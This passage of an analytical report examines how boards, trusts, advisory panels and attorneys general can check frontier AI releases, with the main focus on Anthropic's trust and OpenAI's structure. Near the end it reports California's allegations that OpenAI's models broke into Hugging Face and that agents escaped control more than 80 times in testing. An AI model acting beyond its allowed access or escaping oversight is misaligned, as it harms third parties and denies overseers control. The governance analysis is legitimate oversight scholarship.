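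The trustees can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Like the SSC's members, the trustees have to know an issue exists before they can ask about it.

Anthropic must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps, which lets the trustees object but does not entitle them to block those steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The 2024 charter gave the trust five calendar days to respond to such a share transfer.

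The lawyers provided three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required majority rose as the trust gained power. The reasoning was that a new design might need correcting early on, and that changes should become harder once more was at stake.

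Anthropic did not expect the trustees to vet launches. It wrote that the trust would concentrate on long-range issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust would make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The board would still make the important decisions.

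### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, under a new charter with five classes of stock. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, explains who votes on what.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
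| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the founders' share decides the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same way as the Class A shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, but their shares are all Class N, so neither can vote against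 a director who delays a product.

The founders gained their majority only with the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. An investors' director might not often want to block a product, but Razavi could have voted with the trust's directors to do so without depending on the founders for her seat. The founders can now replace her and both Amodeis.

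### The seat that makes the majority

Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement. When the trust picks this "designated" director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article on the preliminary filing.

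This exception matters because a majority takes four seats and the trust can fill only three on its own. For the fourth it needs either the committee or the staff, so it can't be sure of getting a majority that the founders don't want.

The committee isn't independent of management either. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Nasdaq normally calls for independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board. An executive can therefore help decide whether the trust gets the director it wants.

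Employees would presumably vote with their Class E shares. Holders who join a rival lose these shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft, and 凤凰网 writes that Anthropic seems to have made this kind of employee power official.

It is hard to predict which side the staff would take. Anthropic has hired many people who worry about the risks of AI, and they might support trustees who wanted to delay a dangerous model. But many of them also own ordinary shares, whose price depends on sales, and they know the founders far better than they know the trustees.

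Shareholders can still abolish the trust, but that would be a very clumsy way to settle an argument over one release. 凤凰网 reports that it takes 85% of ordinary shareholders. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the 85%, the founders would still need about 70% of the Class A votes. If only Class A shares count, outsiders would struggle to reach 85% without the founders. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of the whole company and a larger part of its voting shares. The trust can also wind itself up with the board's approval.

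The trust could outlast the founders' control. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and they may choose to give it up ten years after the listing. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time. The trust might then have to wait longer to change the board, unless it can still remove directors before their terms end.

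### Stopping a launch through the board

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a model for release in two weeks. The trustees have seen the evidence and want to stop the release. Marginal risk plays no major role in the case for launching, so the trust's approval isn't required, and management refuses to wait.

| Step | Who must agree | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
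| The trustees obtain and study the evidence | Anthropic, which can withhold information on limited grounds | Days to weeks |
| The trustees decide to intervene | Probably three trustees, a majority whether four or five are serving | Days |
| The trustees ask the directors to act | Nobody, but the directors are free to refuse | A day or two |
| The board votes to stop the launch | Four directors, if all attend | Days |
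| If the vote fails, the trust replaces some of its directors | The trustees alone for three seats; for the fourth, the nominating committee or the employees as well | Weeks to months |
| The new board meets and votes again | Four directors, if all attend | Days to weeks |

These times are estimates, and the slowest ones reflect how long the trust has taken to fill seats in the past.

Management already has the authority to launch a model, so the directors have to pass a resolution to stop it. With a full board of seven, that takes four votes. If the three directors elected by the general vote support the launch, all four of the trust's directors must vote to block it.

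When one of the trust's seats is vacant, as in late October 2026, the board has six members, but a majority is still four. To block a launch, the trust's three directors would need a vote from Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei or Razavi, because a tied motion fails and the launch goes ahead. If one supporter of the launch missed the meeting, three votes out of five would be enough.

A tie could help management if it proposed a motion to confirm the launch. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest, as loops points out. If the new charter keeps that rule, Amodei could pass the motion with the support of only half the board.

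The trustees can't tell the directors how to vote, because directors must use their own judgement, whoever elected them. Suppose two of the trust's four directors thought the model was safe enough. The trustees could remove them, but without replacements, the trust's two remaining directors would be outnumbered by the three chosen by the founders. The trustees would first need to find two replacements willing to vote against management straight away. If one of the seats was the designated one, the committee could put the change to a staff vote, and the launch date would almost certainly pass before the staff voted.

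At best, four willing directors could stop the launch within a few days, but at worst the process would take many months, and by then customers would be using the model and perhaps its successor.

The trust's directors could avoid most of this delay by acting before a dispute arose. The same four votes could probably adopt a rule that no model above a certain level of capability may be released without the board's consent. Even a tied vote would then hold up a release, as long as the chief executive couldn't break the tie. The trustees could look for directors who favour such a rule, which would be a much better use of their appointment power than trying to rebuild the board in the middle of a crisis.

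### Why the directors might listen anyway

The trustees' power to replace directors may influence Anthropic even if they never use it. Anthropic designed the trust on the theory that a majority of directors would have "accountability to the Trust as well as to stockholders", and would therefore think harder about the public before making decisions. The trustees also advise the company's leaders, who have more reason to take that advice seriously because the trustees elect most of the board.

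The listing probably strengthened this threat. A company listed in the US has to report a director's departure within four business days, so the trust could no longer remove someone quietly. Investors would want to know why the trustees had dismissed a director during an argument over a model, and a chief executive might well rather delay the launch by a month than answer that question. The directors are prominent people with other careers, who would probably mind a public quarrel about safety more than losing the seat.

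The trustees' threat to replace directors is more believable over a series of releases than over a single one. The trustees could tell their directors that they won't re-elect anyone who keeps accepting weak evidence of safety.

The trust's influence depends on management believing that the trustees would remove a director. There is no public record of them doing so, and until they do, or credibly threaten to, executives can only guess whether they would.

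### Who has held the seats

The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice until May 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust chose Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. It also chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who later worked in the Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell, but loops infers by elimination that it was the trust. The trust then appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

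When Narasimhan joined, the trust had chosen four of the seven directors. That majority lasted only weeks, because Kreps resigned in May and the seat was still empty in late October. So for almost all of the trust's first three years, the directors it had chosen could not have won a board vote on their own.

The gradual design caused part of the delay, but the last stage could have begun well before 2026. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* counted $13.7 billion raised by November 2024, more than twice the $6 billion that was supposed to trigger that stage. The eight-month countdown started only when Anthropic's board determined that the company had passed $6 billion, so the board, which stood to lose control, decided when it began.

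The empty seat is harder to excuse. The trust has only one major formal power, and by leaving the seat unfilled it gave up the board majority that makes this power matter. If a dispute over a dangerous model had broken out that summer, the directors it chose would have held only three of the six votes. Still, finding a suitable director for a company about to go public can't be easy, and the trustees may have been right to take their time.

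The trust has had trouble filling its own seats too. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and in mid-2024 AI Lab Watch complained that the trust had replaced neither of them. Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five still serving.

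Existing trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The company can give its views but no longer picks the trustees, as it did in the first round, which makes the selection more independent.

One recent departure raises a different worry about independence. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who may later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. A rule against hiring trustees until a few years after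 they leave would remove most of the problem.

Cuéllar's move left the trust with three trustees for about two months while Anthropic prepared to go public. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. The other members are Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

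Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four current trustees, unlike Christiano, made a career in it, and neither did any of the directors the trust has chosen. Bernanke knows about financial crises and Stubbs can read technical evidence, and choosing directors takes less specialist knowledge than judging models. But the trustees must still recognise when a launch is dangerous enough to justify a fight with management, and they currently depend on other people's expertise to do that.

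Narasimhan and Liddell, both directors chosen by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee, KSL reports. They could bring a worrying launch to the full board before it happens, which would save the trustees the first and possibly slowest step in the example above. It is unclear whether the committee can stop a launch by itself.

The LTBT is not publicly known to have stopped, delayed or changed a release. As far as outsiders can tell, management made the decision to pause in November 2026 on its own. The trustees advise in private, so they may have influenced launches without the public knowing. When Robinson left the trust, he said in an Anthropic announcement that he was impressed by how well the company's commitment to safety and public benefit had endured as it grew. His statement is some evidence, since he had seen more than outsiders have, but a departing trustee would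 not use a company announcement to describe a dispute over a model.

### Three years of secrecy

For most of the trust's existence, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. A large majority of shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, but Anthropic had not said how large that majority had to be or who held the voting shares. The critique's LessWrong version added that, after OpenAI's board crisis, it was dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matched what its governing documents said.

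AI Lab Watch found some reassurance in the charter, which required at least 75% of the board, as well as a large shareholder vote, to approve any amendment to the trust's rights. Once the trust had elected most of the board, the directors it chose could block such a change. But the trust agreement might still contain an easier way to bypass this protection. In early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish that agreement, along with a separate voting agreement that might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

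The trust's designers answered the complaint about shareholders but not the one about secrecy. Morley and colleagues defended the failsafe as protecting investors from trustees who misused their power, and called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic wrote that it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others, and that few people get something like this right on the first try. Both points are reasonable, and investors probably wouldn't have put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees nobody could ever remove. But other companies can't learn much from an experiment with secret terms, and the public can't judge whether an undisclosed threshold is high enough.

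Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly on 26 October 2026 as an exhibit to the S-1 for its stock market listing, Rijo reports, which answered critics' objection that it was unpublished. A harder objection to answer comes from Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who found no explicit rule on who has the last word over a release. He told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

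### Two disagreements about who can overrule whom

Published accounts of the trust differ on whether it can block Anthropic's decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that appeared four days before the S-1, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Popular AI, which had access to the S-1, reports that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

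The later account is the better guide to releases. According to the S-1, Class T stock has no vote on general shareholder matters beyond electing and removing its directors. The trustees can in effect veto changes to their own rights, because shareholders need such a large majority to override them, and they have their narrow vote on Risk Reports. They also receive advance notice of some transactions, but this is not a right to refuse them. The trustees have no general power to block a model launch and would need the trust's directors to do it.

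The other disagreement is about whether the founders can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can if the employees side with them, and that they will largely run Anthropic for as long as their special share lasts. Zinner emphasises that a majority of the general vote doesn't let the founders elect the whole board, and that the listing left the trust's majority in place.

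Each is partly right. The founders and employees together can't stop the trust from filling three of its seats, and the founders can't abolish the trust with their votes alone. But the founders can keep someone they dislike out of the fourth seat if the nominating committee refuses and the staff agree. This would hardly matter in most years, but if the other directors split three to three over a release, the designated director would have the deciding vote.

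## Advice without a veto: external panels

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors also advise its leaders, and can change the board if the leaders ignore them. Members of an external advisory panel have no similar power.

An advisory panel gives opinions the company is free to ignore, and it is external if its members work elsewhere. The company may promise to consult the panel, pay its members and answer its recommendations in public, but the panel is still only advisory if the company can lawfully go ahead without its consent and the panel has no say over who runs the company.

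Panel members can try to persuade a decision-maker in private. If that fails, they can publish their objection or resign in protest, so that ignoring them damages the company's reputation. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, add that employees may threaten to leave and shareholders may take up the cause. But publicity depends on members being free to talk, and a member can resign only once, losing access to the company's plans.

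Three external panels have played some version of this advisory role in public view. They dealt with a face recognition policy, an armed drone and a chatbot feature rather than a new frontier model, so their experience is indirect evidence about model releases.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April. The company wanted the council's eight members to advise on ethical questions about products such as face recognition software, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Adams's *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* reports that the council would have met four times that year and made recommendations.

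The council never met, but Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath and one of its eight members, describes the plan for its first meeting in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019). The members were to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft face recognition policy. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them.

The council ran into trouble over its membership. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling on the company to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. Neowin's *Google kills off its AI ethics council just a week after formation* reports that some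 staff also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because they had earlier protested against Google's military work. Alessandro Acquisti, an academic, withdrew within days. Mobile World Live reports that he did not think the council was the "right forum" for the questions it was meant to address.

Google then announced that the council couldn't function as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board". In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Google, 2019), it promised to find different ways of getting outside opinions.

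The council gave no advice, so nobody can tell whether Google would have followed it. Google's employees had no formal role, but they affected the council far more than it affected Google. The episode shows that a panel has little protection when it exists only because the company wants it.

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and other police technology, had an ethics board that gave it a lot of advice. The board held two official meetings a year, with other contact in between. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The Policing Project, a policing research group at New York University, gave the board staff support and drafted its reports.

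For some years the advice seemed to work. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credit the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep face recognition out of its products, withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media, and support legislation to control licence plate readers. The members were judging their own work, but they had little reason to flatter Axon in a statement denouncing it.

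In the spring of 2022 Axon asked the board about a narrow pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use a drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and it began writing a public report.

After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed a much larger project than the pilot on 2 June (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). Axon would place armed drones in schools and other public places in advance and surround those places with cameras streaming in real time. The board had warned against real-time, persistent surveillance for years. Its members wrote that they had pleaded with Axon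 to pull back and that the announcement bypassed the company's commitment to consult them.

Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. That left three if the board had 12 members, as the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* reports, a size consistent with the vote. Axon paused the Taser drone project at about the same time. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The company describes its announcement as an attempt to start a conversation in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

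The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but so did objections from other people. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director had sat on the board, also thanked those who had objected on social media. An armed drone in a school is easy for the public to dislike. Smith had gone ahead despite an 8–4 vote that hardly anyone outside the company knew about, and Axon stopped within days of the objections becoming public.

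By resigning, the members lost their access to the company. Later in 2022 Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which Schuett and colleagues describe as giving feedback on a limited number of products. EFF was sensible to call the drone plan thwarted only "for now", since Axon then bought a military drone maker, according to the headline of Reilly's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. The purchase doesn't mean that Axon revived the school plan, but if it does, the nine former members can't oppose it by resigning again.

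### OpenAI's advisers and "adult mode"

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six, with no explanation of the change.

The council's members would advise OpenAI and ask questions, but the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI had already consulted several of them informally about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages that tell parents their teenager may be in distress.

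Hours after introducing the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he had not warned employees. Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI planned to launch the feature, which became known as adult mode, in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

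In January OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and every member objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could lead users to develop an unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had already told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns, and it kept preparing the launch after the meeting.

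OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now" and still believed in treating adults like adults, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that the company still intended to release the feature. On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. A Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), reports that there was still no launch date in September 2026.

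So OpenAI delayed the product and then put it aside, but it has not publicly ruled it out for good.

### What else was pushing OpenAI

The council deserves only part of the credit, because adult mode had many other problems by March. OpenAI relied on software that estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and The Decoder reports that at times it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would give around 12 million of them access to adult mode.

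According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The article also reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

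Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) notes that the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children. OpenAI was also cutting side projects and closed its Sora video app the same week.

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, though the technical problems alone would have justified the first delay. The best evidence for the council's influence is that OpenAI said it shelved the plan because it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. This is very close to the council's concerns in January. In its earlier explanation, in March, OpenAI had cited priorities.

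The timing suggests that publicity gave the council's objection another way to influence OpenAI. The council's members did not announce the objection, but The Wall Street Journal reported it, apparently between the two March decisions. From then on, anybody suing OpenAI over a death could point out that its own experts had warned it. A company can ignore a private warning about suicide at fairly low risk, but if it launches after the warning becomes public and something goes wrong, it will have to explain that decision in court.

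OpenAI told the council's members that it would launch adult mode over their unanimous objection, and it probably would have if the feature had worked well and investors had liked it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does have the authority to halt a release that would harm users' mental health, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee considered adult mode.

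### When companies listened

Private advice worked best when the company had little to give up by following it and its leaders hadn't yet committed themselves. OpenAI gave up nothing by rewording a message to parents. Axon gave up more by keeping face recognition out of its products, but its chief executive hadn't just publicly promised the feature.

Altman and Smith both announced their plans before hearing their panels out. After that, following the advice meant publicly reversing their decisions, and neither company did so until other people objected too. Private advice may still have had unseen effects, such as giving sceptical employees an argument to use in meetings. But a panel that first hears about a product after the chief executive has posted about it is mostly too late to change the plan.

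This result is discouraging for model releases. Developers often announce a major model in advance, and dropping it would cost far more than dropping a drone that existed only as a concept.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as an independent body of 20 experts that makes binding decisions on individual pieces of content on Meta's platforms. It can uphold or overturn Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. In a 2026 case listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, it required Meta to take down an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman.

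The board also recommends changes to Meta's general policies. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

The Oversight Board's independence from Meta comes from an unusual structure. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Meta appointed the trustees, but it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting the board's budget. Members serve up to three three-year terms, and a committee of the board proposes new members.

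The Oversight Board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model. Its stated powers cover content and content policy. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* treats a ruling on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement as a notable expansion of the board's work, but that case still concerned something a person had posted. If Meta released a model that was very good at making abusive videos, the board could order Meta to remove a particular video from Facebook but could not make it withdraw the model.

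The Oversight Board would like more influence over AI. In *What We're Working on Next*, it says it plans to keep "pressing for" safeguards in the design of large language models, a phrase that implies persuasion. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reports that co-chair Paolo Carozza has mentioned "really preliminary" conversations with other companies, prompted largely by generative AI. The board would need a new agreement with a developer to have any binding role over models.

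Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can bind itself to an outside body's decisions, but Meta probably accepted binding rulings on posts because each one puts little money at stake. It handles an enormous number of posts, and losing a dispute over one of them doesn't affect its profits. A ruling against a flagship model, however, could cost billions of dollars.

### Expertise or cover

External panels can provide expertise that a company may lack. OpenAI's council, for example, includes several people who have spent their careers studying how technology affects teenagers' mental health, and a software company doesn't necessarily employ anyone with that background. Outsiders such as professors can also be blunter than staff because they have other jobs. An employee might worry that calling the boss's favourite project a suicide coach would hurt their chances of promotion.

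Panels can also inform the public. Members of Axon's panel valued seeing products that the police technology company was only considering, and being able to warn legislators and competitors about them. Advice can also affect a model's release. Schuett and colleagues report that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. That committee was internal, so it had better access to information than most outside panels but less independence.

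Critics reply that panels lend a company credibility without giving anyone control over it, a practice known as "ethics washing". OpenAI's timing in October 2025 looked bad. It presented eight experts on healthy technology use on the same day that it announced a product all eight later opposed. If their opposition had stayed private, parents might have assumed that the experts had approved the product.

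But the charge that panels are just public relations doesn't fit every case equally well. It is less convincing for Axon, whose board voted against the company, published reports and then embarrassed it in the national press. A panel shields a company from criticism mainly when outsiders know who is on it but not what they advised. Schuett and colleagues also raise a less obvious danger, that other teams may assess risks less carefully because they assume the panel will catch the problems, even if it meets only a few times a year.

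### Turning advice into a check

*How to design an AI ethics board*, published in April 2023, before the OpenAI board crisis, describes the choices a company faces in setting one up. Schuett and colleagues don't prescribe a single design, but most of the options they discuss can be sorted by how much they would constrain the company.

| Choice | Leaves the panel advisory or dependent | Makes it more of a check |
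|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The company may ignore the panel | A contract with a separate legal entity makes decisions binding, with penalties for breach |
| Override | Management decides alone | The company's directors can override only by a majority as large as the panel's |
| Appointment | The company picks every member | A formation committee picks the first members, who choose their successors |
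| Removal | The company can drop anyone | Removal takes a special majority and a breach of the rules, never an unwelcome decision |
| Money | The company pays the panel directly | A trust holds several years' funding |
| Information | Management sends what it likes | Members can request documents, talk to staff and commission outside audits |
| Meetings | Fixed dates, or when the company asks | The panel can meet urgently, for instance before a launch |

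Legal force matters most for blocking a release. A panel with everything else on the list would be independent and well informed, but the company could still launch. A panel whose decisions were binding would still need the information and the meetings to make them.

The override rule makes experts harder to overrule the more united they are, but still lets the company overrule them if they make a serious mistake. All of OpenAI's advisers opposed adult mode, so under such a rule the company's directors would have needed a unanimous vote to overrule them, and one doubtful director could have stopped the launch. Axon's advisory board split 8–4, so Axon's directors would have needed two-thirds.

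The contract would also have to state which launches need the panel's agreement, including features such as adult mode that are not new models. Even a well-drafted contract can't prevent a launch. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, so if the penalty is small next to the expected revenue, the company can launch anyway and pay it.

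They expect many companies to oppose a board this powerful and note that the law may limit how much authority a company can hand over. In 2023, Meta's was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions.

A developer unwilling to go that far could still promise to consult its panel before announcing a product. Axon broke such a promise, so the promise would need to be in a contract. The developer could also let the panel publish its advice before the launch, with any real secrets removed. This right to publish is harder to evade and takes no authority away from management. If OpenAI's council had had it in January 2026, parents could have read the warning about adult mode two months before a newspaper obtained it.

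## Who can enforce a refusal

If management releases a model after a body with the power to block it has refused, someone needs standing, which is the right to bring that particular complaint to court, and a remedy that comes soon enough to help. The body would want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, because compensation years later would be little use if its aim was to keep the model from the public. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within days in an urgent case, but a lawsuit that goes to trial can take years, as Musk's did.

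### OpenAI's nonprofit against its own business

The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, so if the PBC ignored a refusal, the nonprofit could sue for breach and ask for an injunction. But the SSC is a committee, not a separate legal person. Unless OpenAI's unpublished documents let it sue in the nonprofit's name, the full board would have to decide whether to sue, and nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the PBC. A single board member probably couldn't sue alone. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that being a director does not by itself entitle someone to sue on a company's behalf, though that case concerned an ordinary corporation, not a charity.

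If the nonprofit's board supported the committee, it would hardly need a court. It could replace the PBC directors who had tolerated the launch, and the new directors could order management to withdraw the model, perhaps within days. If the old directors refused to leave, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, could decide who validly sits on the board through a fast procedure that usually takes weeks or a few months.

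A refusal is harder to enforce if the nonprofit board sides with management against its own committee. The contract would then be nearly useless, because the party entitled to enforce it would not want to. The attorneys general would be the only ones left who could enforce the refusal.

### What the attorneys general can do

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general also has a written agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which both sides accept that the San Francisco Superior Court will settle any dispute. The agreement sets no fines, so the attorney general would mainly ask for a court order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises.

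The nonprofit is the party to this agreement, and the PBC is not a separate party. If the PBC's management defied the SSC, the attorney general's most direct claim would therefore be against the nonprofit, for failing to preserve the committee's authority. A judge might order the nonprofit to use its contract and its voting shares. The attorney general could also argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties to the public.

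California's attorney general could take the more drastic step of trying to reopen the restructuring if OpenAI's statement that the SSC could halt releases proved false. California relied on that statement, among others, when it agreed not to object to the restructuring, and it reserved all its rights. An attempt to reopen it would frighten investors, but like dismissing a chief executive, it would be a very large response to one launch.

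The attorney general might not find out in time to act. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice of major corporate changes, such as a change of control or of the PBC's mission, but not of a launch or a refusal by the SSC. Senior PBC staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and more often if needed, while members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available twice a year. The agreement doesn't provide for regular meetings with the SSC. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require notice.

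### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state had announced an investigation in September. It served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

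That is quick for a government lawsuit, but far too slow to stop a launch. OpenAI may have caused part of the delay. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

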